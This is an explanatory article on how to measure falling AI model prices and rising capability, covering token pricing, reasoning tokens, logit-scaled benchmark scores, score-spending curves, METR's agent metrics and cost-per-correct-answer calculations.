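# Measuring AI progress at constant capability and at constant price

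## Prices, tasks and scores: the quantities involved

Large language models generate text, computer code and answers to questions; ChatGPT and Claude are products built on them. Developers also sell access to their models to other businesses through programming interfaces. The customer's software sends text to the model and receives its output, and the customer pays by the amount of text. Every few months new models arrive that score higher on standard tests, cost less, or both. Researchers can measure how fast this market improves by fixing a level of performance and tracking its price, or by fixing an amount of money and tracking the performance it buys. Both methods require data on what sellers charge for each model, how much text the model uses on a task, and how well it does.

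### Tokens and list prices

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, each usually a few letters or a short word, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* explains. Sellers publish prices per million tokens and charge more for output (what the model generates) than for input (what the customer sends). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 6 cents, 4 for input and 2 for output. These are list prices, and large customers may negotiate discounts that are not public.

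Separate prices for input and output tokens are awkward to plot, so studies often blend them into one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses three parts input to one part output, which puts Opus 5.5 at $8 per million tokens. The same model would be $12 at one to one and about $5.45 at ten to one, so a blended price means little unless the reader knows the ratio.

Who sells a model also affects its price. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, so several companies may rent out the same one at different prices. Closed models are available only from the developer and its chosen partners. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) expect competition among the companies that host open-weight models to keep prices near the cost of computing, so they treat those prices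 as the better guide to technical progress. They also found that sellers almost never change the price of a closed model already on sale.

### Reasoning tokens and reasoning effort

Many recent models generate a long stretch of working before they answer. Sellers generally bill these reasoning tokens at the output price, though the customer often sees only a summary of them or nothing. Suppose a question takes 500 tokens and the visible answer takes 300. At Opus 5.5's prices, that costs 0.8 cents. If the model first generates 8,000 reasoning tokens, the bill rises to 16.8 cents, twenty-one times as much, at the same list price. The ratio of input to output tokens is then about one to seventeen, far from three to one.

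List price per token and cost per task, the average cost of one attempt at a task, can move in opposite directions. Gundlach and colleagues note that a reasoning model can be cheaper per token than an older model and still cost more to run, because it uses so many more tokens.

Sellers often let the customer choose how much of this working a model does, through a setting called reasoning effort with values such as "low" and "high". The setting changes the number of tokens but not the price of each token. Researchers then have to decide whether to count one model at four settings as one model or four. Gundlach and colleagues treat each reasoning level of a model as a separate model. Zhu keeps a row for each setting but gives each row of a four-setting model a quarter of the usual weight, so that the model counts once.

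### Benchmarks, scores and the logit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, which most of the price studies use, has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OTIS Mock AIME tests competition mathematics, FrontierMath tests harder mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects.

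*LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, compares models' prices and benchmark scores. In its data, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got the same score at $0.50. The data also include models with the same price but different scores. Mistral Large, from February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, both cost $6.00 per million tokens, but the first scored 36% and the second 56%. All four models came out before long hidden reasoning became common, so the price per token was a reasonable proxy for the cost of answering a question.

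Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so *The Plunging Price of Thought* (Luke Emberson and David Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026) counts GPQA Diamond scores from the guessing level upward. In an example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, 75% on this scale is 81.25% of questions right, which is the 25% from guessing plus three quarters of the remaining 75%.

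There is also the matter of the ceiling. A model at 50% can gain 20 points, and a model at 90% cannot. Many studies deal with this by rescaling the score with the logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score as a number between 0 and 1. The fraction s / (1 − s) is the odds of a right answer. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. At 90% they are 9 to 1, which gives 2.20, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, which gives 4.60. Each time the odds double, the logit rises by 0.69, wherever on the scale that happens. So the rise from 36% to 56% between Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is worth 0.82 on the logit scale, and a rise from 90% to 95% is worth almost as much, 0.75.

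Gundlach and colleagues defend this exchange rate by pointing to earlier work in which scores, away from the ends of the scale, rise with the logarithm of the computing used to produce the answers, and follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the computing used in training grows. That makes the logit a sensible choice for fitting trends, but it does not make the two gains equally useful to a buyer, who may care far more about the last few errors than about the first few successes, or may not care about those errors at all.

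A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so analysts have to substitute a slightly lower score. Zhu uses 99.9%, which has a logit of 6.91. Halving the adjustment, to 99.95%, raises the logit to 7.60 but barely changed Zhu's estimated price trend.

### The score-spending curve

Because effort settings and retries let users spend more on a task, a model now has a score for each level of spending rather than a single score. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note, Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, writes this score as s(x), where x is the expenditure in money, tokens or time. (An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with software tools.) The inverse, s⁻¹, gives the smallest expenditure that reaches a target score.

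Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly when it may spend 1 cent per question, 50% at 10 cents and 60% at $1. Then s($0.10) is 50%, and s⁻¹(60%) is $1. Each tenfold increase in spending raises the score by ten percentage points. Cunningham reports that many published results show roughly this shape, a straight line when spending is on a logarithmic axis. If the curve levels off at 60%, then s⁻¹(70%) does not exist, because the model cannot reach 70% at any level of spending.

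The score that a developer or testing group publishes is normally one point on this curve, the value of s at whatever budget the testers allowed. One point is enough for a model whose curve flattens early, since any generous budget gives about the same result. It is not enough if the curve keeps climbing, because no single score then describes the model. Cunningham's note gives the example of AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, which solved close to 0% of its problems on a single try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

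Effort settings pick out different points on one model's curve, and a newer model has its own curve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that both reached about 27% on FrontierMath. The older o4-mini, on high effort, needed about 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2, on low effort, needed about 5 million. The dollar cost fell only about threefold over eight months, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost around three times as much. The newer model's s⁻¹(27%) is therefore nearly nine times smaller in tokens but only about three times smaller in dollars, so anyone who draws such a curve has to say which unit it uses.

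Testers can trace the curve by running the model afresh at several budgets, or by running it once and scoring the unfinished work at intervals. The results agree only if the model does not plan around its budget. A good planner would, just as a person with a week for a job starts it differently from a person with a day. Cunningham had a single task in mind and is wary of applying the curve to a whole benchmark. Doing so probably works if every question is worth the same, or if the same questions are hard for all models. Neither is quite true of real benchmarks, but the price studies average over questions anyway, and their results are hard to state otherwise.

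### Converting between rates of change

Studies report how fast prices fall as a percentage per quarter, a yearly factor ("thirteen times cheaper") or a yearly change in logarithms, so similar rates can look very different.

Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about 47% a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Each quarter's price is therefore about 53% of the previous quarter's, and after four quarters the price is 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, of the original. That is a fall of about 92% a year, or a factor of about 13.

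Economists prefer the log rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. If a price falls at a log rate r, then a year later it is e^(−r) times what it was, so it has fallen by a factor of e^r. Zhu's main estimate is that the price of a token, adjusted for the quality of the model, falls at a log rate of 0.51. Since e^(−0.51) is 0.60, the price falls 40% a year, or by a factor of about 1.7. A yearly factor of 13 is a log rate of about 2.6.

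| Times cheaper per year | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7% | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1.7 | 40% | 12% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 67% | 24% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 1.61 |
| 10 | 90% | 44% | 2.30 |
| 13 | 92% | 47% | 2.56 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 60% | 3.69 |
| 900 | 99.9% | 82% | 6.80 |

For slow changes, the log rate and the yearly percentage are nearly equal, as in the top row. They diverge for the faster declines further down, which are hard to tell apart by yearly percentage. Declines of 90%, 92% and 99.9% divide the price by 10, 12.5 and 1,000, though the percentages are close together. Log rates also add up over time. Zhu's 0.51 a year comes to about 0.77 over the eighteen months from January 2025 to July 2026, which leaves the price at 46% of its starting level.

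The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the choice of unit. Pplware reports Emberson and Roodman's comparison of AI with DNA sequencing, which became 1.84 times cheaper a year between 2001 and 2025. They say AI's price fell four times faster, which is the ratio of the log rates, about 2.5 and 0.61. Dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 1.84 would instead give about seven. Comparing log rates is sounder, because a price falling steadily at four times the log rate of another falls by the same factor in one year as the other does in four. The ratio of yearly factors has no such meaning, and it would change if the factors were measured quarterly.

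The same arithmetic applies to rising prices. Using one set of price records and three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues studied models priced between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

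## Choosing what to hold constant

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score can fall while the price of reaching the best score rises. This can happen because the two measurements hold different things constant. A constant-capability comparison tracks the price of one score, and a constant-price comparison tracks the score that one budget buys. A frontier comparison fixes neither score nor price, and tracks the best score any model has reached, whatever it cost.

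### What each comparison is for

Measuring progress at constant capability suits a buyer who already knows what a job requires. Suppose an insurer wants software to sort its incoming letters, and 95% accuracy is good enough. The insurer would gain little if next year's models reached 99%. It wants to know when 95% accuracy will cost less than its clerks, so it needs to track the price of that level of accuracy over time.

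A school that pays for a tutoring service out of a fixed grant needs a constant-price comparison, because it will spend the same amount next year and wants to know how much better the tutoring will be. The falling price of last year's tutoring matters to the school only if it plans to spend less.

Governments and safety researchers often need to know what is possible at all, which is a frontier question. If a model could break into a well-defended network for $100,000, a hostile state could afford to use it even though a petty criminal could not. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the high-spending end of the score-spending curve helps show what well-funded actors could achieve, and the low-spending end what people with little money could misuse.

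One model can therefore have two correct headline scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people and were then very hard for language models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% at far higher spending. A buyer with a budget would look at the lower score, while someone who wanted to know whether a machine could do these puzzles would look at the higher one.

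The frontier also matters to people who will never pay frontier prices. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that thoroughly testing the newest models may cost millions of dollars a year, but that the capabilities those tests reveal soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If nobody pays for the tests, society may discover a capability only once it is widespread.

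### One curve, read three ways

On a chart with spending on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, a curve can show the best score that any model on sale achieves at each level of spending. As new models arrive, the curve moves up and to the left. A constant-price comparison measures how far it moves up at one level of spending, and a constant-capability comparison measures how far it moves left at one score. Zhu considers the curve too narrow a basis for a general price index because it covers only the efficient edge of the market.

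Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms, programs that search for the best solution to a problem, have long faced the same choice. *COCO* (2016), a guide to such comparisons, calls the vertical cut "fixed-budget" and the horizontal cut "fixed-target". *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which discusses how much data AI models need for training, named the leftward shift the access effect and the upward shift the performance effect.

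*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the terms "access effect" and "performance effect" to the cost of training compute. Its example of falling costs is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect lets newcomers do what only large investors could do before. The performance effect raises what large investors can do with their own budgets, so they tend to stay ahead.

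A simple equation links the two shifts. Write the best available curve as

logit(s) = a + g·t + b·log10(x)

where s is the score, x is the spending per task in dollars, and t is the time in years. The constant a is the logit of the score that $1 buys at the start. The coefficient g is the yearly gain in logits at constant spending, and b is the gain from spending ten times as much at any one moment. The equation assumes that the curve is a straight line on these scales, and that it keeps the same slope as it moves.

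If x stays constant, the last term does not change, and the logit rises by g a year. If s stays constant, the left side does not change, so the other terms have to cancel out:

g + b·(yearly change in log10(x)) = 0

The base-10 logarithm of the spending therefore falls by g/b a year, so the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(g/b) a year. In natural logs, the rate of decline is 2.30 × g/b a year.

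Take a = 0, g = 0.5 and b = 0.5. These are round numbers, though not far from the 0.68 and 0.57 that Gundlach and colleagues' fit for GPQA Diamond gives, if their price logarithm is base 10, as it appears to be. The equation then gives these scores:

| Spending per task | Score at the start | Score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 38% | 50% |
| $1 | 50% | 62% |
| $10 | 62% | 73% |
| $100 | 73% | 82% |

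At a constant price of $1 a task, a buyer's score rises from 50% to 62% in a year. If capability is held constant at a 50% score instead, the price falls tenfold, from $1 to 10 cents a task. These are two measures of the same half-logit improvement, so adding them together, as if models had become both better and ten times cheaper, would count it twice.

Now suppose that spending on the best model rises tenfold during the year, from $1 to $10 a task. The headline score rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of one logit, half from better models and half from the extra spending. More generally, if spending rises by a factor of 10^h a year, the headline score gains g + b·h logits, and the share that comes from spending is b·h / (g + b·h). Meanwhile, the price of every fixed score still falls tenfold a year. The record costs more because its holders chose to spend more per task. In a similar example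 from Gundlach and colleagues, computing the answers becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1% of performance needs a hundred times as much computation, so the record costs ten times as much as before.

The year's progress and the spending contribute equally in logits, but in percentage points their shares depend slightly on the order. Whichever is counted first adds 12 points, and the other adds 11. The order doesn't matter in logits because the two terms add.

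Extra spending can also be converted into time. In the example, a tenfold increase is worth one year of progress, so a buyer who stays at $1 will reach 73% a year after the big spenders did. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) applies the same conversion to o3. The record on ARC-AGI had jumped from 32% with OpenAI's o1 to 88% with o3 in about three months. But o3 at its high setting used over 1,000 times as much computing as o1 at its low setting, and the published results did not include the two models at equal cost, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure the gain at constant price. Forethought assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, the jump in spending was worth about five years of progress, since 4 to the fifth power is 1,024.

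The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate, which was too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a year after the o3 result, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* already described its efficiency gains as stark compared with the roughly $4,500 a task that a score of 88% had cost a year before. (Forethought put that cost at about $3,000.) OpenAI had also tuned o3, but not o1, for ARC-AGI, so an unknown part of the gain came from preparation for this test, which no choice of rate could correct for.

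### Flat curves and large price falls

The size of the price fall depends on b as much as on g. The table below varies only b, the value of extra spending. It keeps g at 0.5, so performance at a constant budget always rises from 50% to 62% in a year.

| Logits gained from tenfold spending (b) | Fall in the price of a 50% score in a year | Headline score if spending rises tenfold | Share of headline gain from spending |
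|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 92% | 80% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 82% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 73% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 100 times | 68% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 times | 65% | 17% |

The models improve by the same amount in every row, but the monetary value of that improvement depends on b. Where b is large, spending more raises performance a lot, so a year's progress is worth only a modest amount of money. Where b is small, the curve is nearly flat, and a buyer at the start of the year would have needed an enormous budget to match what $1 buys at the end.

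The effect is clearest when both numbers are small. Let g and b both be 0.05. The score at a constant budget then rises from 50% to a little over 51% in a year, which few users would notice, yet the price of a 50% score falls tenfold, from $1 to 10 cents. A year earlier, 10 cents would already have bought a score of just under 49%. The price fall therefore matters a lot to a buyer who needs exactly 50%, but little to one who would have settled for 49%.

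An estimated 100,000-fold fall in price is also suspect. The estimate relies on the curve of capability against spending staying straight over five tenfold steps, and studies seldom have data over such a wide range. A steep fall is more convincing if somebody actually paid the high price at the start.

There is still a good argument for the horizontal cut. *COCO* recommends it because its results are easy to interpret, such as one method reaching the target in a tenth of the time another needs. A price ratio is easy to interpret in the same way, and it doesn't change when an analyst rescales the scores, because reaching 50% costs the same whether the chart shows percentages or logits. The size of a 12-point gain does depend on the scale. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) is more neutral and makes the choice depend on the purpose of the research, the problem and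 the kind of algorithm. That seems right for AI models, because a ratio is easier to read but of little use to the school with the fixed grant.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

This arithmetic assumes that the curve keeps its slope. METR notes that if each generation of models did everything its predecessor did for a tenth of the cost, the drop in the cost of any one score would measure the whole improvement. But curves can also become steeper or level off at a higher score, and Forethought considers either change better progress than a shift to the left alone.

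Suppose the curve steepens. It starts as before, with a = 0 and b = 0.5. A year later $1 still buys 62%, but b has risen to 0.75. The result now depends on where the analyst looks:

- At 1 cent a task, the score is 27% in both years, so neither comparison shows any progress.
- At $1 a task, the score rises from 50% to 62%, while the price of 50% falls from $1 to about 22 cents, a factor of 4.6.
- At $100 a task, the score rises from 73% to 88%, while the price of 73% falls from $100 to about $4.60, a factor of 22.

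The rate of price decline in this market depends on which score is held constant. A study at 50% and another at 73% would find very different rates, and both would be right. The gap between the poorest and richest buyers would also have widened, even though the price of every score above 27% had fallen.

Studies disagree on whether real curves steepen. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) finds that the curves move up over time with no consistent trend in their slopes.

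A more basic problem is that sometimes no earlier model could reach the score at any price. Real curves flatten at the top. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, the line joining one model's results at different reasoning levels typically levels off as the model gets more time. A score above last year's highest plateau therefore has no price for last year, and any figure the straight-line equation gave for it would not be a real price. Epoch AI points out that some training lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computing at the time of use. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* likewise identifies algorithms that never solve the problem as the main difficulty with fixed-target methods.

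Analysts can reasonably start the price series when the first model reaches the score, but this leaves out the task's change from impossible to possible, which may matter more than any later price cut. It also makes the starting price depend on how much the first developer happened to spend. Another solution is to count people as producers alongside models. METR's note describes work by Erol and colleagues, who define the cost of solving a problem as the cost of using the cheapest model or qualified human expert. If only an expert could solve a problem last year, its past price is the expert's fee, and the first capable model lowers that price only if the model is cheaper.

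The constant-price comparison always produces a number, but it can miss a new capability. The Last Ones, a test from AISI, simulates a cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed each model 2.5 million tokens would have seen every generation fail to finish and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

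Near the top of a scale, the score stops being informative. Pilz and colleagues mention handwritten-digit recognition programs, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further progress can show up only in the cost. A constant-price comparison would make the field look stagnant, even if the same accuracy had become a thousand times cheaper.

### METR's other metrics

METR's note lists ways to measure an AI agent when its score depends on its spending. Its "score at fixed expenditure" is the constant-price comparison already described, and its "expenditure at fixed score" is the constant-capability one. Most of the other measures resemble one of the three comparisons, with some adjustment.

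The *score at practical plateau* is the score a model reaches once further spending adds very little. It is close to a frontier comparison, since testers spend as much as is reasonably needed to reach the plateau. METR notes that the metric is undefined if the score never levels off. Even when it is defined, it does not show how much each model cost to reach its plateau, and those costs may be very different.

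The *expenditure-adjusted score* accounts for what a right answer is worth to the buyer. It is the score a free model would need to be as valuable to the buyer as the real model, when the buyer spends the amount that maximizes value minus cost. Suppose a right answer is worth $20 and the earlier example applies, with b at 0.5 in both years. At the start, the buyer spends $1 per question and gets a right answer half the time, which is worth $10 on average, or $9 after the cost. A free model that scores 45% would be worth the same. A year later, the same $1 buys a score of 62%, and the adjusted score is 57%. The $10 setting, with its headline score of 73%, would be a bad purchase because, after subtracting the cost, it is worth only as much as a free model that scores 23%.

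For this buyer, the adjusted score works much like a constant-price comparison, because about $1 is still the best amount to spend. If a right answer were worth $1,000, the $10 setting would score about 72%, compared with about 62% for the $1 setting, and the buyer would care about results closer to the frontier. This metric probably best reflects what a buyer wants. But it requires a value for right answers, which differs between buyers, so two analysts with the same data can reach different results.

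*Human-relative cost* compares a model with a person at constant capability, dividing what the person costs to reach a certain score by what the model costs to reach it. If a person costs $30 and the model $1, the ratio is 30, and a tenfold fall in the model's price raises it to 300. The ratio is the same at every score only if the human and model curves differ by a constant factor in cost. METR usually draws the human curve as steeper, so a model may be far cheaper than a person at low scores but more expensive at high ones, or unable to reach them at all. The ratio can still be calculated after models have overtaken people at every level of spending, when several other human-based metrics become undefined.

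METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. It is formally a constant-price comparison because the testers cap each model's spending, but METR has set the caps high enough for success rates to level off, which makes it closer to a frontier measure. METR's note also describes a newer metric, the expenditure horizon, that fits none of the three comparisons. The agent and a person receive the same budget, and the metric is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. An agent that does better than the person at $100 and $1,000 but worse above $5,000 has an expenditure horizon of $5,000. The result can be unstable when the agent's and the person's performance improve with budget at similar rates, because a small error in measuring either one then moves the crossing point a long way.

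## Working out what a task costs

Each of these comparisons needs a figure for the cost of a task, but sellers publish only prices per token. An analyst has to find out how many tokens of each kind the model used, apply the right price to each kind, and decide how to account for failed attempts.

### From a price list to a bill

The cost of one attempt is

cost = uncached input × input price + cached input × cached-input price + output × output price + other fees

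Cached input is text that the seller has recently processed and kept, such as a long set of instructions that opens every request. Reusing it takes little computing, so sellers charge less for it. Output includes the reasoning tokens. The cost per task on a benchmark is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of attempts.

OpenAI's *Pricing* page, in a copy from September 2026, lists GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens, $0.175 per million cached input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Suppose an average attempt reads 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and generates 3,000, of which 2,500 are reasoning:

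- 2,000 uncached input tokens cost 0.35 cents.
- 8,000 cached input tokens cost 0.14 cents.
- 3,000 output tokens cost 4.20 cents.

The attempt costs 4.69 cents, and a benchmark of 500 such tasks costs $23.45.

The most common mistake is counting some tokens twice, because the totals in a seller's usage report may already include smaller counts such as cached or reasoning tokens. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which compares models at reading legal documents, subtracts cached tokens from total input for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and does not add reasoning tokens, because the reported output already includes them. An analyst who charged all 10,000 input tokens at the full rate, added the cached ones again and then added the reasoning tokens to the output would get 9.59 cents, about twice the true cost. For two other models, the paper used the charge returned with each request, which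 is better where a seller provides it.

Repeated runs cause a similar error. Epoch AI often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times on one model and records only the total tokens, so Gundlach and colleagues divided the total by the number of runs before applying prices.

Even a correctly calculated average can be imprecise, because a few attempts may account for much of the spending. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, bought answers to the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost a median of 10.5 cents a problem but a mean of 21.6 cents, and its most expensive call cost $1.99. That call made up 31% of the total, and without it the mean would have been 15.5 cents. The mean is still the right figure for a buyer, who pays for the expensive calls too, but 30 problems give only a rough estimate of it. Moon's 95% interval runs from 11 to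 37 cents.

Moon also included the cost of wrong and empty answers in the total, and compared the reconstructed cost with the change in the account balance. Few studies make this comparison, though it is the simplest way to catch a mistake in the formula.

### Paying for the failures

A cheap attempt that usually fails may be a bad buy. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of getting one right answer to a problem:

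cost-of-pass = C / R

Here C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success comes on attempt n with probability (1 − R)ⁿ⁻¹ × R, so the average number of attempts needed is 1/R. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is four times the average cost of an attempt.

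Their results on the 2024 AIME include a case where the ranking changes twice:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $4.40 |
| Cost per attempt | 0.75 cents | about 2 cents |
| Success rate | 15.8% | 77.1% |
| Cost per success | 4.7 cents | about 2.6 cents |

o3-mini is cheaper per token, but it uses so many more tokens that each attempt costs nearly three times as much. It also succeeds nearly five times as often, so each success costs less. The published cost per attempt for o3-mini is rounded to a cent, so its true cost per success could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 cents. It costs less per success throughout that range. In general, a model that costs less per attempt costs more per success whenever its success rate is lower by a larger factor than its cost per attempt.

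The last row divides one average by another, and the result can be badly wrong. In the same data, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, cost 0.022 cents an attempt and succeeded 12.5% of the time. Dividing gives 0.18 cents per success, about fifteen times cheaper than o3-mini. But that figure is correct only if the small model had a 12.5% chance of solving each problem, which it plainly didn't.

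Erol and colleagues calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem separately. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, and a human expert answers instead, at an assumed $20. With the expert available, the average problem costs $15.33 using Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 using o3-mini. The first figure equals the expert's fee for 23 of the 30 problems, averaged over all 30. Each model had eight attempts at each problem, so Llama's successes must have come from about seven problems that it solved roughly half the time. If it had a 12.5% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 20 of them at least once.

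The independence assumption is reasonable for repeated attempts at one problem, but a benchmark's average score is a poor guide to what retries can achieve. Moon's figures have the same weakness. GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.5 cents per correct answer and Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents, but Fable solved all 30 problems and Terra missed two. Terra had only one call per problem, so we can't tell from the data whether retries would have solved those two or only added to the cost.

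Cost-of-pass also assumes the buyer can recognise a right answer for free. If checking costs k per attempt, the formula becomes (C + k) / R. Suppose a tutor paid $60 an hour takes a minute to check each AIME solution. A success then costs $6.36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1.32 with o3-mini, and o3-mini's advantage grows from 1.8-fold to 4.8-fold because the buyer also pays to check the failures.

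A buyer who cannot check answers might take several and keep the most common one. Erol and colleagues tried this with three and four votes on six sets of problems, using the models that do not reason at length, and it did not lower the cost of a right answer on any set. For such a buyer, the single-attempt score matters more than the cost-of-pass, and so does the damage a wrong answer does, which the formula leaves out.

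### Why the price of a token misleads

The two models in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison both scored about 27%, so differences in success rate do not enter into it. The older, o4-mini, used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, against about 5 million for GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's price list gives $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so each token from the newer model cost 3.2 times as much. The bills are

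- o4-mini: 43 × $4.40 = $189
- GPT-5.2: 5 × $14 = $70

The newer model was therefore 2.7 times cheaper. Epoch AI reports this as "roughly 3x". A buyer who looked only at the price list would have expected it to cost three times more.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* also reported a price of $14 at the launch in December 2025. The token counts are less exact. If Epoch AI rounded them to the nearest million, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.0. A factor of 2.7 over eight months is a factor of 4.4 a year, and a factor of 3 is 5.2 a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly 5 to 10 a year, so rounding alone could move this example from just outside the range to just inside it.

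Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 290 problems in the main tiers. If each token count covers one pass through them, o4-mini cost 65 cents a problem and GPT-5.2 cost 24 cents. Dividing by the 27% score gives $2.42 per correct answer for o4-mini and 89 cents for GPT-5.2.

Such reversals are common. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Moon reports that a later version of the paper, with 336 comparisons, found about one in three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across all nine sets ($643 against $527).

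On one AIME problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero and ranked the models again, 70% of the reversals disappeared. This is consistent with *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. However, Chen and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy, so some of the more expensive runs may have produced better answers.

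A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per task. GPT-5.2 cost 1.4 times as much per token as GPT-5.1, which the programmer Simon Willison described on his weblog as a rare increase. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the new model needed fewer tokens, so complex tasks should cost less overall. A given task costs less only if GPT-5.2 uses less than about 71% of the tokens that GPT-5.1 uses, which anyone can test by running both models.

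Any such test has to include the effort setting. Leaving it out of the request does not make models comparable, because their defaults differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists "none" as that model's default, while Moon found that the default was medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for Fable 5.

### How pricing choices change the answer

The FrontierMath example is small enough to recalculate under other assumptions. The rows that include input use a made-up 20 million input tokens per model.

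| Pricing choice | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, standard prices | $189 | $70 | 2.7 times |
| Output only, three-to-one blended price | $83 | $24 | 3.4 times |
| With 20 million input tokens, none cached | $211 | $105 | 2.0 times |
| With 20 million input tokens, 90% cached | $196 | $77 | 2.6 times |
| Output only, batch price for GPT-5.2 alone | $189 | $35 | 5.4 times |
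| Output only, batch price for o4-mini alone | $95 | $70 | 1.4 times |

A blended price that weights input to output tokens three to one understates both bills here, because most of the spending goes on output. It also changes the ratio between the bills, since output costs four times as much as input for o4-mini but eight times as much for GPT-5.2. A study that uses one blend for both old models that answered briefly and new ones that reason at length will misstate the trend.

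**Input and caching.** Epoch AI's comparison counts only output tokens, but input can add up too. According to Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath results, models can run Python code while they work on the problems. Each time the code returns a result, the model has to read it, usually along with everything that came before. Caching makes most of that rereading cheap, and the discount has grown. A cached token costs a quarter of the normal input price on o4-mini and a tenth on GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's cached input is cheaper even though its fresh input costs more.

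Caching can save buyers a lot in practice. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to model sellers, shows on its *GPT-5.2* page an average input price of $0.859 per million tokens at the seller with most of the traffic, against the listed $1.75. Buyers would pay that average if 57% of their input came from the cache. Gundlach and colleagues ignored caching for GPQA Diamond, which used about one-twentieth as many cached tokens as input or output tokens. They included it for SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens make up much of the cost, but had to use current cache prices because they had no historical ones. Zhu's list prices include neither caching nor private discounts, so if those savings grew, buyers' costs fell faster than Zhu's data show.

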